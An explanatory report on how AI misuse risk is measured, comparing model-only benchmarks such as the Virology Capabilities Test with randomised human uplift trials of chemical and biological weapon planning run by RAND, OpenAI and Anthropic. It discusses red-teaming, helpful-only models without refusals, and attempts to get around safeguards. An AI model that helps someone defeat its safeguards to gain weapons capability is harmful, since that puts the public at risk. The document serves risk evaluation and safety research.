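# Human participants in AI misuse evaluation: what model-only benchmarks miss and what uplift trials measure

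## What is uplift, and how is it measured?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change that access to an AI model causes in what a person can achieve, compared with what they could achieve without it. Before a company releases a new model, it has to judge whether the uplift would let someone do serious harm that they could not do otherwise. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and governments worry most about biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Finding dangerous knowledge in a model is not enough to show that it provides uplift, because libraries and search engines already hold a good deal of that knowledge.

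### Benchmarks, red teams and trials

Much of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give to a model with no human user involved. Testers compare the model's score with those of other models or with a reference score from human experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test results published with the model's release in September, includes a typical example. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, while the experts who sat the test averaged 0.221. The test involved no beginners or laboratory work, so it doesn't show whether a beginner who consults the model could do more in a laboratory than a beginner with a search engine.

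In a red-team exercise, testers act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model. Much of their skill lies in elicitation, getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools or repeated questions. Anthropic asked its expert red-teamers to rate the help they got from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight at the level of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Raters compared the model with other sources of help, but they had to imagine what those sources would have provided. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-team reports rarely measure what a motivated person could do with conventional tools, so it remains unknown how much capability the model adds.

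Participants' own estimates have the same weakness. Anthropic's card also describes an exercise that gave teams of PhD biologists and specialists in using language models 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. They may have been right, but all five teams had the model, so the exercise did not test that claim.

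A randomised trial measures uplift by comparing two groups that attempt the same task. Researchers randomly assign participants to a model group, which has access to the model, or a control group, which has only other resources, usually the internet without AI. The result depends heavily on what the control group may use. A person cannot attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model, so researchers use the control group's results to estimate how the model group would have done without it. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in their access to the model, so a gap in their results is evidence that access caused it.

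Policy researchers call such an experiment a human uplift study, or an uplift trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running one. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110.

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess how much language models would help a novice carry out a cyber-attack. Experts divided an attack into tasks and scored models on each against expert performance. The institute concluded that models might increase a novice's capability on a limited number of tasks. It acknowledged that it had no baseline of people working without a model,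 so its conclusion is an informed opinion rather than a measurement of uplift.

### Stating the size of the effect

Suppose that a trial records only whether each participant succeeds. Write p₁ for the success rate in the model group and p₀ for the success rate in the control group. Uplift is the difference between these two rates, and researchers express its size in three common ways:

- Absolute difference = p₁ − p₀
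- Risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
- Odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The names come from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness. Here, "risk" means the chance of success. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a success rate of 15% means odds of 15 to 85.

The choice of measure can change how a result looks. Take two invented trials, one of a hard task and one of an easier task:

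| Invented trial | Control group | Model group | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 | 3.35 |
| Easier task | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |

In both trials the model adds ten successes for every hundred people. Success triples on the hard task, from 5% to 15%, but rises by only a fifth on the easier one, from 50% to 60%. If we count failures instead, the easier task shows the larger relative change, because failures fall by a fifth there, from 50% to 40%, and by about a tenth on the hard task, from 95% to 85%. The odds ratio avoids this problem, since swapping success for failure just gives its reciprocal. However, readers tend to mistake it for a risk ratio, which it exceeds whenever the model helps, and by a wide margin when success is common.

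The absolute difference in success rates is the natural starting point for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. A ratio is more useful when the trial task is much easier than the real one. If only one person in a thousand could do the real task unaided, a ten-point gain in a laboratory exercise would not carry over, but a threefold increase conceivably might. Using the ratio this way assumes that it carries over, which the trial cannot check.

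Vaccaro and colleagues favour a ratio, U, which divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone. They favour it because it has no units, so it can be compared across studies with different outcome measures. They suggest a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher, but a success rate cannot rise fivefold if more than 20% of the control group succeeds. In the easier task above, a model that helped everyone succeed would only double the rate. Ratios of marks out of 100 have a different weakness, because they depend on what level of performance is marked as zero.

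When nobody in the control group succeeds, U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability, meaning that the model lets people do a task they could not do without it. That reading is sensible if the true baseline success rate is zero, but a small control group can have no successes even when the rate is higher. With a true rate of 14%, a control group of 20 people would have no successes about one time in twenty, and a single success in the model group would then be flagged as a new capability.

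### The model, the person and the setting

The case for involving people in misuse evaluation is that the harm an AI model can do depends on the person using it and the setting as well as on the model. A system whose behavior depends on people as well as machinery is called sociotechnical. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applied this older idea to the testing of generative AI. The paper draws on safety engineering, which once examined the parts of a system one by one and judged the whole by the sum of the results. That approach suited constrained industrial processes, but it fails where people and software interact freely, because the danger can come from how the parts combine.

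Their framework has three layers, each adding context. Capability evaluation tests the model and its components in isolation. Human interaction evaluation covers what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the layers with misinformation. A capability test can show that a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who reads them and how the application labels them, and the effect on public trust depends on institutions such as fact-checkers.

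The same reasoning applies to weapons. A model may be able to answer a technical question correctly, but a given person may not be able to ask for that answer, recognise a mistake in it or act on it. Acting on it can require tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a task and find hard to pass on in writing. The outcome also depends heavily on whether suppliers check their customers and whether the authorities notice. Uplift trials cover the middle layer, the person using the model, but they cannot show how many people would attempt an attack or who would stop them.

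Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested only capability, while evaluations of the other two layers were rare. They describe the boundaries between layers as gradual. Red-teaming, for instance, tests capability, but a researcher who studies how much effort the tester needed also learns about human interaction.

Evidence from testing indicates that the same model can produce different uplift for different users, and that uplift can be negative. The AI Safety Institute found that language models could sometimes coach people and solve their problems in ways that web search could not, but that the models of 2023 were also wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off. In 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while the others carried those errors into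 their plans.

### Threat models and thresholds

Researchers therefore have to say whose uplift they mean. A novice has little or no training in the field tested, although each study sets its own limit, while an expert has substantial training or experience in it. Researchers choose between them based on a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, with what resources and by what steps. Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce a known kind of weapon. In CB-2, a well-resourced team develops a new kind, using the AI model in place of a specialist whose expertise very few people have. A trial with novices provides evidence about CB-1 but little about CB-2.

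Researchers must also choose which version of the model to test. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and those refusals lower its score regardless of its capabilities. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, which has no refusals or other safeguards. Anthropic used one for most of its red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, and noted that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Such a test estimates how much the model could help someone who had defeated its safeguards. The released version should help a would-be attacker less, although the AI Safety Institute reported in 2023 that basic prompting broke models' safeguards immediately.

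Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what novices could do with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is more than some trials require of participants.

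Some thresholds concern what a model does without a person's help, rather than how much it helps a person. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, for example, covers a model that finds and exploits serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies Astra as the company's first model to reach that level and describes the tighter security and monitoring OpenAI introduced as a result. Comparing people with and without access to Astra would not have shown whether it had reached that level.

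The thresholds that do concern help to people leave room for judgement. OpenAI requires the assistance to be "meaningful", and Anthropic's CB-1 applies to a model that can "significantly help", but neither definition gives a number. If 5% of a trial's participants succeeded without the model and 15% succeeded with it, a developer would still have to decide whether tripling the success rate, or adding ten successes per hundred people, was significant. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model passes CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. The definitions also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, so a study designed around the earlier wording may not quite measure what the current threshold covers.

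### The dispute over the word

Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents. The research organisation RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, including ordinary gains at work. The AI Safety Institute tied it to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic's usage has a similar focus on weapons but, according to the paper, lacks a methodological definition. The paper also reports that OpenAI seldom uses the word, and applies it to changes in performance between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

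The account of OpenAI is based on a 2024 document and needs qualifying. Fortune (2025) reported the company's concern that its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift", allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons. Here, "uplift" refers to what people can do with a model's help. Anthropic uses the word for both the expert ratings from 0 to 4 and trials, so it can refer to either expert opinion or experimental results.

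Another criticism of the word "uplift" is that it implies improvement. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement, but they keep the term because it has become the accepted name. The guidelines recommend "treatment effect", the standard term in medicine and economics, because an effect can be positive, negative or nil. They also recommend that researchers drop the "uplift" label and specify the AI system, outcome, population and comparison. This takes more words, but the short form can be very ambiguous. "An uplift of 2" could mean a middling score on Anthropic's scale, a doubling of performance in the notation of Vaccaro and colleagues, or a gain of two percentage points.

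## Why can a model's benchmark score mislead about misuse?

Estimating uplift from a benchmark score requires assuming that the model's user could not have found the answers elsewhere, that they would have known what to ask, and that correct answers would have led to finished work. A model can score high even if any of these assumptions is false.

### From a correct answer to a finished task

A benchmark score measures how often a model is right, but doesn't compare that with what people can do without the model. A model can therefore score well on questions whose answers anyone could look up. For example, ProtocolQA, a section of the LAB-Bench biology benchmarks from the research organisation FutureHouse, asks models to find errors that the developers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the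 risk* that an attacker could get the correct published protocol. A model could therefore do very well on ProtocolQA without giving the attacker anything they couldn't get without it.

Test developers can reduce this problem. Researchers at SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, dropped questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) if non-experts could answer them with a web search, according to its post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. A high VCT score therefore suggests that a model can supply hard-to-find knowledge. But one person's failed search for one answer is weak evidence of what a determined person could learn in several months from manuals, videos and courses.

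Experts write the questions in expert terms. By the time a VCT question reaches a model, a virologist has decided which details of the failed experiment matter and described them in the right vocabulary. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that people still often read such scores as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices, who may lack the knowledge to ask good follow-up questions or spot a wrong answer. Even trained scientists have some trouble with this. When Anthropic had its science fellows red-team Mythos 5.1, the fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to frame questions that drew out useful information.

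SecureBio accepts that asking a detailed troubleshooting question takes some expertise. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only expert help is enough, and that VCT covers the problems found at that point. This is plausible for a patient beginner, but only a study of beginners can test whether they get that far.

The person must then carry out the advice. Written tests generally don't measure the physical skill that laboratory work requires, which researchers call somatic tacit knowledge, or the difficulty of getting access to an equipped laboratory. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons emphasise both obstacles. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also note that quite a lot of people already have access to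 laboratories.

Benchmark questions are also short, while a real project has many steps, any of which can fail. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 tends to miss how errors compound over a multi-step programme, a weakness that single questions would not reveal. Developers have built longer tests in response. On two multi-step virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. But longer tasks are harder to mark. Anthropic plans to retire a DNA-design test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work. The automatic marking can pass designs that would fail and reject some that might succeed.

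The problems so far all make a benchmark exaggerate what a person could do, but a benchmark can also understate it. Most benchmarks are single-shot, meaning the tester asks the model each question once and marks the reply. A person can talk to a model for hours, ask it to reconsider, compare its answers with those of other models and revise a plan. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, argue that single-shot scores could be too low for this reason. On one of their eight benchmarks, novices with several models outscored the best model alone. Added tools can also help. Luca Righetti of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that outside developers may need months after a release to build them, so a test run before release would miss their effect.

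Refusals can greatly affect a score. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet did better than a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Those few may have been easier. Still, a tester who marked refusals as wrong answers would have badly underrated what Opus 4 could offer someone who got past the refusals.

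### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much a benchmark score and uplift can differ. Suppose a project has five steps, and success at one step does not affect the chance of success at another. A person in the model group completes a step if they ask the right question (probability 0.7), the model answers correctly (0.9), and they act on the answer correctly (0.8). A person in the control group completes a step with probability 0.45. The benchmark score is 0.9 throughout.

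- One step, one attempt = 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504
- Five steps, one attempt at each = 0.504⁵ ≈ 0.033
- One step, up to three attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.504)³ ≈ 0.878
- Five steps, up to three attempts at each = 0.878⁵ ≈ 0.52

The same arithmetic for the control group starts from 0.45:

| Invented example | Control group | Model group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, one attempt | 45% | 50.4% | 1.1 |
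| Five steps, one attempt at each | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.8 |
| Five steps, up to three attempts at each | 40% | 52% | 1.3 |

If we took the benchmark score as the chance of completing each step, we would expect 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the model group to finish the project. With one attempt per step, only 3.3% do. With three attempts, 52% do, although the benchmark score is the same. Most of that rise comes from persistence, since the control group also climbs, from 1.8% to 40%. The extra attempts make the model look more dangerous by absolute difference, which grows from about 1.4 to 12 percentage points, but less dangerous by risk ratio, which falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

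The example also shows that improving a model's score may raise the success rate less than improving users' questions. If the model answered every question correctly, the success rate with one attempt per step would rise from 3.3% to 5.5%. With the original model, if users asked the right question 90% of the time instead of 70%, the success rate would rise to 11.4%. If users still asked the right question 70% of the time, a model that scored 0.8 would give no uplift, because they would complete each step with probability 0.448, slightly below the control group's 0.45.

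The figures for three attempts assume that people notice when a step has failed and that each attempt is independent of the others. Both assumptions may be too generous. If the model instead repeats the same wrong answer every time for the one step in ten that it gets wrong, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 0.823, and 38% of the model group finish, which is fewer than in the control group. In a real trial the model group usually has the internet as well, so people could look elsewhere, but only if they suspected that the model was wrong.

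### What VCT and LAB-Bench measure

VCT has 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio collected more than 500 questions from 68 virologists, who drew on their own experiments and had nearly six years of research experience on average. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without writers and reviewers knowing each other's identities. The test covers dual-use methods, which can serve both ordinary research and misuse, but it leaves out general molecular biology and material SecureBio judged too hazardous.

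In the usual format, each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 24% of the questions right. This helps explain why the experts averaged only 22.1%.

To get that average, SecureBio gave each virologist questions in the areas where they said they were most competent. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and their own colleagues. SecureBio then compared each expert's score with a model's score on the same questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists in this comparison, and people often cite this result as evidence that AI had overtaken experts in virology.

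o3 outperformed virologists who worked alone for up to half an hour and could not ask colleagues, which does not show that it would outperform a virology laboratory. In the SecureBio post, a virologist recalls that researchers with a failed experiment would show pictures of their cells to several colleagues who specialised in the technique. The answers marked as correct on VCT are also the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio interprets this to mean that individual experts are worse than it had expected at finding this consensus, and that models are good at it because their training data contains so much expert opinion.

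Newer models have surpassed o3's result. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, scored higher than every expert who had taken the test, as GPT-5.5 had in April.

| Model | VCT score | Comparison with experts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | Above 75% of them | SecureBio |
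| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | Above 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | Above 94% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | Above all | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | Above all | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Above their average | Anthropic |

FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to measure whether a model could be a useful research assistant in biology, and published scores from human experts for comparison. Its multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recall scientific literature, read figures and tables, search databases, work with DNA sequences, design cloning experiments and identify errors in protocols. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about biological risk because it targets practical knowledge relevant to work with viruses, whereas LAB-Bench relies on published information about biology in general. By June 2025 they regarded LAB-Bench as largely saturated. Anthropic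 had used four of its sections to test Claude Opus 4 that year, but did not include it in the biological risk tests for Mythos 5.1.

### What a low score can rule out

Once someone has built a benchmark, others can cheaply run the same questions on every new model before its release. Ho and Berg call benchmarks the only kind of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. In mid-2025, benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations that Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of scores that spans more than three years and nine companies. A comparable record from human trials would be very hard to assemble.

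A stronger defence is that low scores are informative even if high ones are not. If a model gives worse troubleshooting advice than a virologist even when experts word the questions, it is unlikely to replace a virologist in a real project, where a novice has to word the questions, carry out the advice and get through every step. The benchmark mostly leaves out things that make the real task harder, so failure on the benchmark is good evidence of failure on the real task. Ho and Berg agree that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they regard a good score as highly ambiguous. Companies relied on the same reasoning and, according to Righetti of METR, could until recently point to scores below those of experts to help rule out danger.

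A low score is reassuring only if it reflects what the model is capable of, which a score full of refusals does not. The test also has to be easier than the real task, including for a user who can ask repeatedly and add tools. Using experts as the dividing line has a further weakness, because a novice can benefit from an adviser who is worse than an expert. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet scored about 5% on VCT. A model that scored 15% would fall short of the experts' 22.1% but still do about three times as well as those novices. A score below the expert average can be evidence that a model does not replace an expert, but it cannot rule out uplift.

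### Saturation

Leading models now outscore the experts on most of these tests. Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks and found that the best score on VCT's text-only questions had risen more than fourfold in about three years. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio called many biology evaluations "pretty much saturated".

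The argument from low scores no longer applies once a model outscores the experts. VCT arrived too late to offer that reassurance about the leading models. When SecureBio compared older models with its experts, it found that Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist. Google had released that model in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio had this result.

Saturation can also mean that scores are too close to the maximum to separate one model from another. The two meanings led to a small disagreement in 2025, when Anthropic described VCT as saturated because Claude Opus 4 had beaten the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Both positions are reasonable, because VCT could still rank models but could no longer be used to rule out danger.

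It is now less clear how well VCT ranks the top models. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard differences of this size as meaningful for its CB-1 threshold.

Developers have written harder questions. SecureBio's World-Class Bio tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have, and SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, again above every expert tested. Harder questions make it possible to rank models again for a while, but they restore the rule-out argument only if models score below the experts, and they do not show whether a novice could use the answers. Marking is also a problem. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and asked how anyone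 can measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

Anthropic describes its automated biological tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging Mythos-class models, and also uses expert and non-expert red-teaming. Red-teaming also lacks a control group.

### Calibrating a benchmark against people

A high score would be more informative if researchers knew how much uplift usually went with it. To find out, they would need to run trials using several models with different benchmark scores, keeping the task, the kind of participant and the control group's resources the same. They could then plot uplift against score, use the plot to predict a new model's uplift, and check the prediction with another trial. Righetti of METR proposes something close to this, with regular trials to validate the benchmarks that developers run between trials.

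A single trial cannot show how benchmark scores relate to uplift. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in the model group could switch freely between models from three companies, and two new models became available before the trial ended. This was realistic, but the result does not correspond to any one benchmark score. To measure the relationship, a trial would have to assign some people to a weaker model, some to a stronger one and some to none. It would probably need more participants, because the difference in results between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between a good model and no model.

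Researchers could also measure each step separately. From participants' conversations with the model, they could estimate how often people asked the right question, how often the model answered correctly, and how often people acted on the answer properly (0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 in the worked example). These estimates would show whether a model that answers 90% of experts' questions correctly does as well on novices' questions. The work is laborious, and METR lists finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation among the practical problems that future trials must solve.

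Researchers would need to update any calibration between benchmark scores and uplift regularly. New models may score higher than any in the trials, and the relationship between score and uplift could change above the tested range. People are also getting more practice with chatbots, so the same score may correspond to more uplift next year than it does now.

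## Do models help people write plans and protocols?

In a planning trial, participants write a plan or a laboratory protocol and experts grade it, but nobody carries it out. Two trials published in 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from access to a model, which means chance could plausibly explain the gaps between the groups. In Anthropic's trials since 2025, people with a model have scored well above people with only the internet, but graders have kept finding errors that would make the plans fail.

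### The trials of 2024

In the earlier trial, three RAND researchers asked 36 people, from novices to experts, to plan a biological attack in teams (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each team wrote its plan together, so the researchers had far fewer plans to compare than participants. The teams also used public versions of the models, which refused some requests and may have helped less as a result.

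OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which participants worked alone. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 alongside the internet and barred the rest from generative AI. Participants had five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. An expert from Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that designed the tasks, graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

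On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students 0.25 points higher. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear change in originality, speed or how hard people found the tasks. Part of the gain in completeness may come from models' long, detailed answers, since people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find.

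The larger gain for experts doesn't show that expertise makes GPT-4 more useful. OpenAI gave the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

OpenAI called the result inconclusive because none of the gains was significant after it corrected for the number of comparisons. It compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, for a total of 50 comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If GPT-4 had no effect and the 50 comparisons were independent, at least one would pass that test 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.1%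 for 50 comparisons.

Critics objected that total accuracy is the natural measure of whether GPT-4 helped, and that a single measure needs no correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The correction is also stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap, as they do when the same people attempt all five tasks. OpenAI argues that methods designed to avoid false alarms suit safety testing badly, because missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. However, researchers who pick their measure after seeing the data can nearly always find something significant. The critics' case would be much stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure in advance, but it doesn't report doing so.

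The trial was also too small to reliably detect modest effects. With 25 people in each group, a test at the usual 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). At a 0.1% threshold, the gap must be more than 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 gave no help.

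It was also unclear how much an extra 0.88 points would matter to an attacker. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as grounds for increased concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. GPT-4 probably gave experts a little help with written tasks that took 20 to 30 minutes each.

### Anthropic's acquisition trials

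*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants. The control group had basic internet resources, and two other groups also had a helpful-only version, without safeguards, of either Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

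| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to defeat the plan, but Anthropic reports that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer than plans written without them. Deloitte staff who questioned the models directly over three days thought Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but found that it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

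Anthropic attributes the contrast with RAND's earlier result to two years of progress in models. That progress probably explains much of the contrast, but Anthropic's participants also had a model that did not refuse, and the two studies used different expert graders and rubrics. The gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is better evidence that the model matters, because both groups did the same task under the same rubric. However, the Sonnet group used an early version of the model that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released.

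Anthropic had decided that a total uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. It adopted similar limits for the trial, although it considered a written plan a much weaker test than a real attempt. Opus 4 scored 2.53, below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule out danger and released the model with stronger safeguards.

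That caution was sensible because the ratio is imprecise. Anthropic does not define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6, so the true value could easily have been above 2.8. Anthropic also does not say whether it assigned people to groups at random. With groups this small, a few unusually able participants could noticeably change the averages.

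### The ceiling on a ratio

A more basic problem is that no model could have reached the upper limit of 5, the ratio that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. With the control group at 25%, even a group that wrote perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high.

| Control group's score | Highest possible ratio | Score needed for a ratio of 2.8 | Score needed for a ratio of 5 |
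|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | Impossible |
| 37% | 2.7 | Impossible | Impossible |

Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define the term. If raw uplift means the absolute difference between the two scores, this limit was also impossible to reach, because the model group would have had to score 105%.

The lower limit was still reachable in this trial, since a score of 70% would have crossed it and the Opus 4 group came within seven points of that. But a limit stated as a multiple of the control group's score gets harder to reach as that score rises. Once people with only the internet score above about 36%, even perfect plans give a ratio below 2.8, which Anthropic's 2025 limits would have classed as acceptable. Easier tasks, more skilled participants or better websites could raise the control score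 that far without making the model any less dangerous.

A developer can avoid this by running a small pilot with the control group before it sets the limit, or by making the task hard enough that people without the model score close to zero. A task that hard makes the ratio unstable, because a difference of a few marks in the control group would change it greatly. Reporting the absolute difference alongside the ratio reduces both problems. For Opus 4, the absolute difference was 38 points, about half of the 75 points the control group missed.

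### The virology protocol trial

Anthropic later changed both the task and the participants. In the trial it reported with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it asked PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The procedure is already published but is difficult even for experts. Participants had 16 hours of working time. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked 18 places where a single error would make the whole procedure fail.

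| Group | Number | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working without a person | 5 runs | 4.0 |

A control group of six people with only internet access averaged 37% of the marks, compared with 64% for people with Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the difference as significant. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

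The comparisons between models are less reliable. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures on average than people with Opus 4.5. With ten people in each group, that difference could be chance. It could also reflect the schedule, because Anthropic spread the 16 hours over four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and three days in the Opus 4.6 trial. Anthropic labels only the Mythos Preview version as helpful-only, so refusals may explain some of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

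The ranking changes when uplift is measured as the ratio of the model group's score to the control group's. The ratio was about 1.7 for Mythos Preview, while Anthropic had reported 1.97 for Opus 4.5 in 2025. By this measure the newer model gave less uplift, although its users made fewer critical errors. But the two trials had separate control groups, of six and eleven people, and a stronger control group lowers the ratio even if the model group does just as well. The lower ratio therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview was less helpful.

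For this trial, Anthropic replaced the multiple with a fixed benchmark. It would consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18. This benchmark has no ceiling problem, but it measures how good the protocols are rather than how much the model improved them, so a group of excellent virologists might meet it without AI.

The average number of failures is also a poor guide to how many protocols would work. If each of the 18 points failed independently and with equal probability, an average of 4.3 failures would mean that each point was right with probability 0.76, and only 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%, of protocols would have no critical failure. At the benchmark of 1.8, the figure would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. Errors in real protocols probably cluster, because a person who misunderstands one part is likely to get related parts wrong, and this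 would leave more protocols with no errors. Still, a model could move users much closer to the benchmark while hardly any of them produced a sound protocol, and a fairly small further improvement could then lead many of them to produce one.

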